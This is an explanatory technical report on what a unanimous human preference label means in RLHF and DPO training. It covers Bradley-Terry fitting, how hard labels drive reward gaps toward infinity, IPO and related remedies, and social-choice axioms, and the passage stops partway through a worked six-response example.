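# What a unanimous human preference label should be taken to mean in training

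## How a human comparison becomes a training label

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Developers first train it on a huge amount of existing writing, which makes it fluent, but it can imitate bad answers as readily as good ones. So they add a later stage called preference training, in which people read two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The developer then adjusts the model to produce more responses like the ones people picked. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Meta collected more than a million such comparisons for its 2023 chat model, according to *Llama 2* (2023).

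A comparison is usually stored as a prompt, a "chosen" response and a "rejected" response, which makes the choice look certain. This report calls a label unanimous if every recorded vote favours the same response, so a label based on a single vote is always unanimous. A unanimous label might mean that everybody would make the same choice, or that the developer paid one person to compare the responses and that person hesitated before choosing. Training requires some interpretation of the label, and following one comparison from start to finish helps show the options.

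### From two responses to one record

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of why annotators disagree, includes a prompt asking whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response (A) lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the other (B) answers in 53 words that it depends on personal preference. An annotator, typically a paid contractor, reads both and picks A.

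Developers obtain such pairs in different ways. Llama 2's annotators wrote the prompts themselves, and two variants of the model supplied the responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI's labelers for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. The researchers then split each ranking into all its pairs. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 comparisons, each based on one person's judgment. These comparisons were far from independent, and when the researchers shuffled them all into one dataset, the model trained on them overfitted after a single pass.

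The format for storing comparisons used to allow more than a win or a loss. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people compare one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. For each pair, their database held two numbers that added up to one. A clear choice put all the weight on one clip, a tie put half on each, and pairs that the person could not compare were left out. The same format could also have held 0.8 and 0.2. The usual format today, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, is a triple of prompt, preferred response and rejected response, which cannot record a value like 0.8. In Meta's production system for chat characters, described in *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), the target for a pair is exactly 1 if one response won and exactly 0 if the other did. A target of 1 for the chosen response and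 0 for the rejected one is called a hard label, and a target strictly between 0 and 1 is called a soft label.

### What drops out on the way

The number of votes is the first information lost when a comparison becomes a label. Some datasets only have one vote per item. *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that PRISM gives each conversation to one participant, so no two people rate the same item. When several people vote, Zhang and colleagues describe majority vote as the standard way to combine their votes, and it records a two-to-one split the same way as a three-to-zero one. The split often can't be recovered later, because few public datasets keep the individual votes. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, which has three to five annotators per pair, was originally released with only combined scores.

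Ties lose information in a different way. In MultiPref, the dataset behind the necklace example, two crowdworkers and two screened experts judge every pair, and they may call it a tie. The two experts disagree on 50.1% of pairs. With two voters, a disagreement leaves no majority, so the tie-breaking convention determines the experts' "majority label" for about half the dataset.

Averaging scores can keep a close call from becoming a hard label. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) asked annotators for a score from −3 (response 1 much better) to 3 (response 2 much better), with no zero on the scale. It then averaged the three scores that agreed best, rounded the result, and left zeros out of reward-model training. Suppose two annotators find response 1 slightly better and a third finds response 2 slightly better. Their scores of −1, −1 and 1 average to −0.33, which rounds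 to zero, so the comparison is left out. A majority vote would have produced a hard label for response 1.

Preference strength is how much better an annotator finds one response, as distinct from how many annotators choose it. Llama 2's annotators had to pick a side and then grade their choice, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure". Every comparison became a chosen-rejected pair, whatever its grade. The grade was used only to set a margin, an extra amount by which training pushed the chosen response to outscore the other. For Llama 3, Meta kept the grading but removed the margin because its benefit diminished as the data grew. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the team trained on pairs in the top two grades and discarded pairs with similar responses. Strength therefore determined only whether a pair was included. Wang and colleagues, by contrast,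 use the strength score in their loss function.

All the histories in the following table can end as one and the same record: A chosen, B rejected, target 1.

| What happened | Votes for A | Unanimous? |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator found A significantly better | 1 of 1 | Yes |
| One annotator was unsure, had to choose, and clicked A | 1 of 1 | Yes |
| One labeler ranked nine responses and put A fifth, B sixth | 1 of 1 | Yes |
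| Three annotators all chose A | 3 of 3 | Yes |
| Two annotators chose A and one chose B | 2 of 3 | No |
| Two annotators split and the tie-breaking rule favoured A | 1 of 2 | No |

The last two rows are not unanimous, but a developer who receives only the finished dataset cannot tell them from the others.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To learn from these records, a developer needs some link between "people chose A" and a number that a program can raise or lower. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a score, the reward $r$, and assumes that the probability $p$ of A winning depends only on the difference between the two scores:

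$$p = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Christiano and colleagues compare the way reward scores predict human preferences to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' Elo points estimates the chance that one beats the other. The reward gap is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. If $p$ is the estimated probability that a human prefers the chosen response, the gap equals $\log(p/(1-p))$, the logarithm of the odds.

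| Preference probability $p$ | Odds | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 0.67 | 2 to 1 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 4 to 1 | 1.39 |
| 0.9 | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |
| 0.999 | 999 to 1 | 6.91 |
| 1 | – | no finite value |

Towards the bottom of the table, small changes in probability correspond to large changes in the gap. Moving from 0.5 to 0.8 requires a gap of 1.39, while moving from 0.99 to 0.999 requires the gap to grow by 2.31, even though no realistic number of annotators could detect that difference on one pair.

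The scores have no natural zero, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. More generally, the survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) states that the data determine the scores only up to an added constant. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning preference strength, adds that scores can be meaningfully compared only between items connected by similar training comparisons. A reward of 7 is therefore uninformative on its own, and a preference label provides information only about differences between scores.

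### Fitting the scores, then the model

A reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single score. Training adjusts it to make the recorded choices probable. If $g$ is the score of A minus the score of B, and $t$ is the target for A, the loss for one comparison is the cross-entropy that Christiano and colleagues used:

$$-\big[\,t\log\sigma(g) + (1-t)\log(1-\sigma(g))\,\big]$$

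With a soft label of 0.8, this loss is lowest where $\sigma(g)=0.8$, at a gap of 1.39. With a hard label, the second term is zero and the loss is $-\log\sigma(g)$, which keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimizes it.

Hard labels can still express uncertainty when the developer keeps each person's choice. Suppose ten people compare A and B, eight choose A, and the developer stores ten separate hard labels. Their total loss is lowest at $p=0.8$, just as it would be for a single soft label of 0.8. If the developer takes a majority vote first, only one hard label remains and the 0.8 is lost. If only one person ever saw the pair, the 0.8 was never in the data, and the reward model can approach it only by pooling what it learns from similar pairs. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, note that this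 pooling works in the limit: if true preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the fitted probabilities converge on the true ones as the dataset grows. That result does not establish how close they will be for a dataset of ordinary size.

The reward model then trains the language model, which the field calls the policy. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training raises the expected score while charging a penalty for departing from the reference policy, the model as it stood before preference training:

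$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response. The KL term is the average log ratio of a response's probability under the new model to its probability under the reference policy, taken over responses the new model writes. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty. Without it, the new model could drift towards strange text on which the reward model's scores mean little, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

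Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to merge the two steps. For any reward function, the best policy under the penalised objective has a known form: take the reference policy's probability for each response, multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescale so that everything adds up to one. Read backwards, the reward of a response is $\beta$ times the log of how much more probable the policy makes it, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only differences between responses to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself, with $y_c$ the chosen and $y_r$ the rejected response:

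$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

This is direct preference optimization, or DPO. It needs no separate reward model and generates no text during training. The expression inside $\sigma$ is still a reward gap, so the table above still applies. With $\beta=0.1$, the value Meta used for Llama 3, a preference probability of 0.8 corresponds to multiplying the odds of A against B by $4^{10}$, roughly a million, relative to the reference policy. Small changes to the probability of each word can produce a factor this large because they multiply over a response of hundreds of words.

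Developers often combine the routes. Meta's Llama 3 team trained a reward model on all its accumulated comparisons and used it to select the best of 10 to 30 sampled responses as further training examples. The team then ran DPO on the latest batches of comparisons, so a recent comparison could influence the model twice. *CharacterFlywheel* describes a small DPO step for urgent safety and style fixes, followed by reinforcement learning against the reward model's scores.

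### What the probability is a probability of

The formulas work the same whatever $p$ stands for, and researchers have used it for quite different things.

Azar and colleagues treat the label as random because it depends on which person is asked. On this definition $p$ is the share of a population that prefers A, and it can be 0.8 even if every person is perfectly sure. The population therefore needs to be specified. For InstructGPT it was a team of about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Two people drawn at random agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, so if the team had split in the same proportion on every pair of responses, about 84% would have preferred the more popular response. The split surely varies between real pairs, from nearly unanimous to nearly even. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the usual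 model also ignores differences between people, since it assumes the same probability whoever supplies the label.

Christiano and colleagues used the same equation to model a single human overseer whose choices are somewhat unpredictable, so the probability describes how reliably one person would repeat a choice. Direct measurements of this reliability exist but are small. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use remembered facts about a user, ten participants judged identical pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, and choices of "slightly better" were so unreliable that the researchers excluded them from later tests. The task is also specialized, but if people would reverse a choice fairly often, that choice is weak evidence of what everyone else prefers.

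Probability can also mean credence, or how confident one should be that A really is better. That presupposes a fact for the annotators to be right or wrong about. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) separates this possibility, in which annotators give evidence about some matter, from two others, in which they extend the designers' own judgement or exercise authority as representatives of the public. Suppose annotators are giving evidence, each is independently right 70% of the time, and neither response is favoured in advance. One vote for A then justifies a credence of 0.70, and three votes out of three justify 0.93. Two votes against one justify only 0.70, the same as a single vote, but a majority-vote label records the two-to-one and unanimous results identically. Coyne accepts that a yes-or-no summary may be defensible where the target is an objective fact, but holds that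 a percentage should be passed on where the target is what a community thinks.

These quantities can differ widely. In the necklace example, four in five people might prefer the long answer, and each of them would perhaps say so again next week, but there may be no fact about which answer is better. When annotators compare two mathematical proofs, one of which contains a subtle mistake, most might choose the flawed proof, and choose it again on a second reading, while anyone who had checked the algebra would put the chance that it is better close to zero.

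### The competing readings

Researchers and developers have read a unanimous label, explicitly or through their choice of loss function, in at least six ways.

- Everyone in the relevant population prefers A, so a probability of 1 is the correct thing to fit.
- A ranks above B, and the model must respect that order, but the label leaves the size of the gap open.
- One or a few people drawn from a possibly divided population happened to choose A.
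- A true preference exists, and with some probability the annotator recorded it wrongly.
- The annotator held a graded opinion, perhaps a very slight one, and the form offered only two boxes.
- The developer's selection of annotators, instructions and filters produced the agreement, and a different procedure would have shown dissent.

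## The label as a certain preference, fitted as a probability of one

Read literally, a unanimous label means that everyone prefers A, so the correct preference probability is 1. Developers who train on hard labels adopt this reading by default, whether or not they believe it. The mathematics goes wrong at exactly 1, but there are decent arguments for this reading.

### The case for taking the label literally

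Some comparisons are lopsided. If a prompt asks for the capital of France, and one response names Paris while the other is garbled text, almost everyone would prefer the first. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which adds direct comparisons to NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 ratings, argues that annotators make fewer errors on strong preferences than on slight ones, since it is fairly clear when one response is much better. For such pairs, $p$ might well be 0.99 or higher.

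Early in training, a target probability of 0.99 has almost the same effect as a target of 1. Each pass over a pair pushes the reward gap $g$ upwards in proportion to the target minus $\sigma(g)$. At a gap of zero, the push is 0.5 for a target of 1 and 0.49 for a target of 0.99. At a gap of 3, the values are 0.047 and 0.037 respectively. The difference becomes important only near a gap of 4.6, where the push towards 0.99 stops and the push towards 1 continues. If a developer stops training before that point, rounding 0.99 up to 1 makes almost no difference. Rounding 0.8 up to 1 matters more, because the push starts at 0.5 instead of 0.3 and continues past a gap of 1.39, where it should stop.

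Any one pair of responses rarely receives many votes. This limits the argument that hard labels correct one another, which relies on the fitted probabilities in the Bradley-Terry model approaching the true ones as votes accumulate. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots where 130 models shared more than 1.7 million comparisons and each took part in over 26,000 on average. In reward modelling, $N$ responses often yield only $N/2$ comparisons, so each response is compared only once. Estimating a separate score for every response would take at least on the order of $N\log N$ comparisons.

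A neural network instead computes each score from features of the text, and so pools votes across similar pairs. Sun and colleagues prove that the network's predicted probabilities converge on the true ones, even though nobody judges the same pair twice. The proof assumes that the true reward varies smoothly with the features, that the network's size is suitably controlled, and that training gets close to the best available fit. The guaranteed rate of convergence slows as the number of features grows, and language models represent text with thousands of them.

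The theorem is the strongest formal support for training on hard labels, but it doesn't support the belief that $p$ is 1. It treats each label as one random draw. Under its assumptions, hard labels are harmless because enough similar pairs have the opposite label to pull the estimate back from 1.

The guarantee is also weakest for lopsided pairs. A small error in the estimated probability $p$ becomes an error in the reward gap roughly $1/(p(1-p))$ times as large. An error of 0.005 shifts the gap by 0.02 when $p$ is 0.5, and by about 0.5 when $p$ is 0.99. Sun and colleagues conclude that annotators should compare responses fairly close in reward. Rounding up to one describes people most accurately when a pair is near-certain, but the data also determine the size of the gap least precisely for those pairs.

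The remaining argument is about capacity. A model shared across many prompts cannot adjust one score without changing others, so it may never fit a label of 1 exactly, and the infinite value at the bottom of the Bradley-Terry table may not matter in practice. Judging this argument requires knowing what happens when the model can adjust each score freely.

### From certainty to an infinite gap

Azar and colleagues answer this with an objective that covers both RLHF and DPO. Let $\mu$ be the policy that supplied the responses for comparison, and let $\Psi$ be any function that never decreases as its input rises. For a given prompt, the objective is

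$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y\succ y')\big)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $p(y\succ y')$ is the probability that an annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$. The policy earns credit for writing responses that people would prefer to those from $\mu$, and $\Psi$ sets how much credit each level of preference earns. The penalty for leaving the reference policy is the usual one.

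If $\Psi(q)=\log(q/(1-q))$, the log-odds, and preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the objective becomes the ordinary RLHF objective, and DPO has the same optimum. Under that model, the log-odds of $y$ beating $y'$ are $r(y)-r(y')$. Averaging over $y'$ leaves $r(y)$ minus a constant, which does not affect which policy is best.

For any $\Psi$, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi(p(y\succ y'))\big]\Big)$$

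Suppose there are only two possible responses, A and B, and $\mu$ produces them equally often. Half the time A meets a copy of itself, where the probability is 0.5 and the log-odds are zero. The other half it meets B. Its average credit is therefore $\tfrac12\log(p/(1-p))$, and B's is the same number with a minus sign. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

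Preference training multiplies the odds of A against B by the last factor, which takes the following values for a few choices of $p$ and $\beta$.

| Preference probability $p$ | $\beta=10$ | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 4 | $4^{10}$, about 1 million |
| 0.99 | 1.58 | 99 | about $9\times10^{19}$ |
| 0.999 | 2.00 | 999 | about $10^{30}$ |
| 1 | no bound | no bound | no bound |

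Large factors like those in the right-hand column are normal for long responses, and a developer who wants smaller ones can raise $\beta$. At $\beta=10$, even a preference of 0.999 only doubles the odds. But in the bottom row, $p=1$, so the denominator $1-p$ is zero and the log-odds are infinite. Dividing them by $\beta$ leaves them infinite, so the optimal policy never produces B, whatever the value of $\beta$.

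A penalty designed to keep the policy near its starting point can fail completely, because the KL divergence stays finite even when the policy gives a response zero probability. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, moving all the probability onto A produces a KL divergence of $\log 2$, or 0.69. Even at $\beta=1000$ the penalty is only 693, and an infinite reward gap outweighs it.

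A finite gap also leaves the reference policy some influence. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, point out that if the reference policy strongly favours the rejected response, the optimal RLHF policy can still favour it. With $p=0.8$ and $\beta=0.1$, the odds of A over B rise about a millionfold, which is not enough if the reference policy made B a billion times more probable than A. Yang and colleagues consider this the optimal trade-off between reward and penalty, not a failure of RLHF. They fault DPO's assumption that the best policy always favours the chosen response, and they add a constraint to the RLHF objective to make it hold. The trade-off is easy to accept when A is a 356-word answer and B a 53-word one, since any particular long text is far less probable than a short one. With $p=1$ there is no trade-off, because an infinite factor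 overrides any reference policy that gives A some probability.

So far $p$ has been the true probability. Azar and colleagues make the more practical point that a dataset can produce an estimate of 1 even when the true probability is well below 1. Suppose $p=0.8$. Three independent annotators will all choose A about 51% of the time, and a single annotator's label is always unanimous. The optimum fitted to unanimous votes for A gives B zero probability, although one person in five prefers B. If the single annotator prefers B, the optimum instead gives zero probability to A, which most people prefer.

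### What keeps the gap finite in practice

No computer reaches an infinite gap, so in practice something must stop the gap from growing. The loss itself only slows the growth. Rafailov and colleagues show that each DPO update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\sigma(-g)$, which is 0.5 at a gap of zero, 0.2 at 1.39 and 0.01 at 4.6. They credit this weighting with preventing the degeneration they saw in a simpler version of the method. For a hard label, however, the weight never reaches zero or changes sign, so the loss keeps acting to widen the gap, more and more weakly, until something else stops it.

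In ordinary RLHF, much of the restraint comes from the reward model. Azar and colleagues observe that reward models trained on 0-or-1 preferences are underfitted in practice, partly because developers regularise them, deliberately limiting how closely they can fit the data. If training ends with a reward gap of 2 on some pair, the implied preference probability is 0.88. The developer then freezes the reward model and trains the policy against it. At $\beta=1$ the optimal policy multiplies the odds by $e^2$, about 7, and at $\beta=10$ by about 1.2. The strength of the penalty matters again because the reward is finite.

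DPO has no stage at which the reward gap is frozen. The gap is $\beta$ times the change in the policy's log-odds, so the policy can fit the label more closely only by moving further from the reference policy. Underfitting a reward model makes it somewhat less accurate on the labels but keeps the resulting policy closer to its starting point. A DPO developer can make a similar tradeoff only by restraining the policy itself, such as by stopping early, which Azar and colleagues accept as a partial remedy.

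Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum even when preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model, but the proof assumes that some finite set of rewards minimises the reward model's loss. If every label is hard and no labels conflict, a sufficiently flexible reward model has no such minimum. The proof therefore does not justify removing the reward model in this case, where removing it matters most.

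Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, restore the reward model that DPO omits but keep DPO's simple training procedure. They first train a reward model on the comparisons, then use a squared-error loss to train the policy so that $\beta$ times its change in log-odds matches the reward gap between the two responses. This target is finite whenever the reward model's outputs are finite. The hard labels influence the policy only through these gaps, which come from a separately regularised model.

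Yang and colleagues assume, for part of their analysis, that no pair has a fitted probability of exactly 0 or 1, and note that this holds automatically when a model's parameters are bounded. That is true, but fitted probabilities can still be extremely close to 0 or 1. A gap of 20, for example, is finite but corresponds to a probability within about two billionths of 1, and at $\beta=0.1$ it changes the log-odds by 200.

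Whether the labels conflict matters more. A reward model still learns a sensible probability of 0.8 from ten hard labels that split eight to two if they come from ten pairs it can't tell apart. If it can distinguish the pairs, it can give each its own score gap and widen all ten without limit. More generally, once the scores rank every chosen response above its rejected partner, doubling them all lowers the loss further. Fisch and colleagues think the case where the model can distinguish the pairs is closer to reality, since policies can have billions of parameters and datasets often have one annotation per pair.

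Even when limited capacity does constrain the fit, it doesn't reliably make the policy cautious. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, construct a policy with three responses and one adjustable number. Raising that number makes the first response more probable and the second less probable. The true rewards are 2, 3 and 1, so the second response is best. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first response and the third, and people prefer the first 73% of the time, training must raise the number to match that rate, which makes the best response less probable. The fitted policy then implies that 88% of people prefer the first response to the second, when the true figure is 27%. Its average true reward is also lower than before training.

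Gopalan and colleagues derive this for unlimited data with no recording errors and a large $\beta$. More votes on the same mix of pairs would not help, because DPO selects the closest reward function that the policy can express, and which one is closest depends on how often annotators compared each pair. A shared model may well be unable to fit every label, but the labels it fits poorly are not necessarily the less trustworthy ones.

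### IPO: keeping the label and capping its effect

Azar and colleagues' own remedy is to change $\Psi$. The log-odds function is unbounded, so it assigns infinite value to a preference probability of 1. They replace it with the simplest bounded choice, $\Psi(q)=q$, and call the result identity preference optimization (IPO). The policy now maximises the probability that people prefer its response to one from $\mu$, minus the usual penalty.

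The two-response example shows what changes. A meets itself half the time and B half the time, so its average preference is $\tfrac14+\tfrac12p$. B's is $\tfrac14+\tfrac12(1-p)$. The difference is $p-\tfrac12$, and the best policy satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(A)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}{\pi^*(B)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}=\frac{p-\tfrac12}{\beta}$$

At $p=1$ the right-hand side is $1/(2\beta)$. With $\beta=0.1$ this is 5, so training multiplies the odds of A against B by $e^5$, about 148. A preference of 0.8 gives a factor of about 20 and 0.99 gives about 134, so going from near-certainty to certainty now changes very little. Raising $\beta$ also works as intended, since at $\beta=10$ a certain preference changes the odds by only about 5%.

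To train on recorded comparisons, IPO needs a loss that uses labels in place of the unknown $p$. Write $h$ for the log-ratio on the left of the last equation, with the chosen response as A and the rejected one as B. The derivation counts each comparison in both directions. In one direction the outcome is 1 and the squared error is $(h-1/\beta)^2$. In the other the outcome is 0 and the squared error is $h^2$. The sum of the two is lowest halfway between their separate minima, so up to constants the loss for one comparison is

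$$\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

Unlike the DPO loss, this loss rises again if the policy overshoots the target. It also reflects split votes if the developer keeps them. If eight of ten annotators choose A, then at $\beta=0.1$ eight labels pull $h$ towards 5 and two pull it towards −5. The loss is lowest at the average of these ten targets, 3, which matches the formula for $p=0.8$.

Converting IPO's target into DPO's terms shows how heavily IPO discounts a hard label. A log-ratio of $1/(2\beta)$ corresponds to a reward gap of $\tfrac12$ for every value of $\beta$, and under the Bradley-Terry model a gap of $\tfrac12$ means a preference probability of 0.62. For an isolated pair, IPO with a hard label therefore reaches the same log-ratio as DPO with a soft label of 0.62. Azar and colleagues do not offer 0.62 as an estimate, and IPO does not rely on the Bradley-Terry model. But a developer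 who switches from DPO to IPO at the same $\beta$ substantially changes how much one vote counts.

IPO still takes the label literally. The target is 5 whether one hesitant annotator chose A or three hundred confident ones did, and it is the same for the necklace question as for garbled text. This fixed target limits the damage from a preference wrongly treated as certain, but it puts the same limit on how strongly the model learns a preference that really is certain.

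Fisch and colleagues identify another odd consequence of the fixed target. Adding a label that agrees with the existing ones can weaken the preference the model learns. Suppose annotators prefer C to B and B to A, and the reference policy is indifferent among all three. At $\beta=0.1$, IPO sets each gap in log-probability to 5, so C ends up 10 above A. If we add a label saying that C is also preferred to A, its target is 5 as well, and the best compromise among the three labels reduces the gap between C and A to about 6.7. The gap shrinks even though the new label supports C, because the target doesn't depend on how strong the evidence is.

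### Winning responses with almost no probability

Fisch and colleagues prove that an infinite gap does not guarantee that the model will produce the chosen response. They consider a dataset in which no response appears in more than one pair, and a policy with a separate parameter for each response. Each pair can then be fitted independently, and its loss approaches zero only as its gap goes to infinity. This holds for every positive $\beta$, which in their account can slow convergence to this solution but can't change the solution.

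Any policy is optimal if it gives zero probability to every rejected response and a nonzero probability, however small, to every chosen one. An optimal policy can therefore put nearly all its probability on responses that appear nowhere in the dataset, including nonsense, and almost none on the responses that annotators chose.

The DPO loss can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely, because it depends only on the ratio of the two responses' probabilities. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, note that multiplying both probabilities by the same number leaves the loss unchanged. Suppose the reference policy gives two long responses a probability of $10^{-40}$ each, and after training the chosen one has $10^{-60}$ and the rejected one $10^{-100}$. The odds have moved by a factor of $10^{40}$ in favour of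 the chosen response. At $\beta=0.1$, the reward gap is 9.2 and the loss is about 0.0001, close to its minimum of zero, even though the model has become $10^{20}$ times less likely to write the response that the annotator preferred.

A theorem about what is optimal does not show that training will reach it. To illustrate how training could get there, Fisch and colleagues analyse a toy language model that picks each word independently of the others. Take a chosen response "gold makes a good gift" and a rejected response "gold makes a poor gift". The words they share cancel out of the comparison, so DPO raises only "good" and lowers only "poor". As training continues, the probability of "good" rises and the probability of every other word falls, including the four others in the chosen response. Eventually "good good good good good" gains the most probability, and the chosen response becomes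 extremely unlikely. Fisch and colleagues prove that an upper bound on the chosen response's probability never rises during training in this model, and that the decline is faster when the two responses are similar.

Real datasets often violate the assumption that pairs share no responses. When one labeler ranks nine responses and the developer splits the ranking into 36 pairs, the second-best response wins seven comparisons and loses one. That one loss is still enough to drive its probability to zero relative to the best response, because the 36 labels are mutually consistent and a flexible model can widen the gap in every pair without limit. Azar and colleagues found the same outcome when they used DPO to train a three-response policy on a complete ranking. The policy converged on the top response at every $\beta$ they tried.

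Replacing the hard label with a soft one, or DPO with IPO, gives the ratio between the two responses' probabilities a finite target, so lowering the loss no longer requires pushing the rejected response down for ever. But neither change determines the probabilities themselves. Jiang and colleagues explicitly criticise IPO for this, and Azar and colleagues give a small example in their appendix. If the comparisons only involve two of three possible responses, infinitely many policies achieve the lowest IPO loss, because the third response can have any probability as long as the other two keep the right ratio.

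RLHF computes its explicit penalty on text that the new policy generates. If the policy moves its probability onto strange responses, it will generate them, and the penalty will increase because they are unlikely under the reference policy. DPO and IPO evaluate the policy only on the recorded pairs, so they may miss such a shift. Jiang and colleagues and Fisch and colleagues therefore both add a term that rewards the policy for keeping probability on text typical of the reference policy. That term is needed even if every preference probability in the dataset is correct.

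## The label as a ranking the model must respect

A target of exactly 1 causes trouble largely because of the size of the reward gap it requires. A more modest reading requires only that the learned reward rank A above B when everyone prefers A to B, whether the gap is 0.1 or 20. Even this seemingly minimal requirement can fail, because a linear reward that minimizes the training loss can still rank B above A.

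### What the reading requires

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, state this reading in terms of social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. Each annotator is a voter with a complete ranking of the candidates, each of which is a prompt paired with a response. An aggregation rule combines the voters' rankings into a collective ranking. For a reward model, that ranking is the order of the scores it gives the candidates.

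Ge and colleagues ask whether such a rule satisfies two axioms:

- **Pareto optimality:** if every voter ranks A above B, the collective ranking does too.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if there is a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model can express it, the rule returns that ranking.

Every standard voting method satisfies Pareto optimality, but only some satisfy the majority condition. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) concede in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that perfect unanimity is unlikely in practice, but they think Pareto optimality still matters because a rule that violates it overrides the strongest possible consensus.

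Some engineers also hold that order is what matters. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue that a reward model needs only order consistency, meaning that its scores put any two responses in the same order as the true rewards. It does not have to predict preference probabilities accurately, and any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward will do. Their paper, *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, is the conference version of the work that proved convergence for hard labels.

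To test this, they trained ordinary classifiers to predict from one response at a time whether it won its comparison, and used the classifier's output as a reward. Existing reward models supplied the preference labels. They then generated 500 responses per prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Across more than 12,000 runs, the classifiers generally picked better responses than Bradley-Terry models, although Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

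Picking the best of 500 responses uses only the order of their scores, while RLHF with a KL penalty also uses the sizes of the gaps. Suppose one reward model scores three responses 0, 1 and 2, and another scores them 0, 1 and 10. Picking the best response gives the same result under both, but at $\beta=1$ the optimal RLHF policy multiplies the odds of the top response against the middle one by about 2.7 under the first model and about 8,100 under the second.

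Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, find that the penalty can make RLHF's worst-case result much worse. In their model, users differ in how useful they find each response, and a number $s$ measures how reliably each user picks the more useful of two. They study the ratio of the best average usefulness any policy could reach to the average usefulness RLHF reaches. If the policy may move any distance from the reference policy, only the top-scoring response matters, and the worst-case ratio grows no faster than $s^2$. If the policy must stay within a fixed distance, the ratio can grow exponentially in $s$. So a developer who takes only a ranking from the labels needs another source for the sizes of the score differences before running RLHF.

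### Six responses and three voters

The Bradley-Terry model gets the order only partly right in the construction that Ge and colleagues use in their proof. The version below has three voters and six responses, each described by two numerical features. Three of the responses, marked with a prime, are near-copies of the other three.

| Response | Features | Rank for voters 1 and 2 | Rank for voter 3 | Votes won, of 15 | Fitted linear reward |
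|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 1st | 6th | 10 | 0.93 |
| a′ | (1.9, 1) | 2nd | 5th | 9 | 0.89 |
| b | (1, 1) | 3rd | 4th | 8 | 0.50 |
| b′ | (0.9, 1) | 4th | 3rd | 7 | 0.46 |
| c′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 5th | 1st | 7 | −0.04 |
| c | (0, 0) | 6th | 2nd | 4 | 0 |

The voters disagree about every pair except one: all three rank c′ above c.

Suppose first that the developer can set each response's score freely. The Bradley-Terry model then ranks responses by their Borda score, the share of votes a response wins against randomly drawn competitors. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the lowest loss, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, so each response's average predicted win rate equals its actual one. The average predicted win rate is the same increasing function of the score for every response, so a response with a higher actual win rate must have a higher score.

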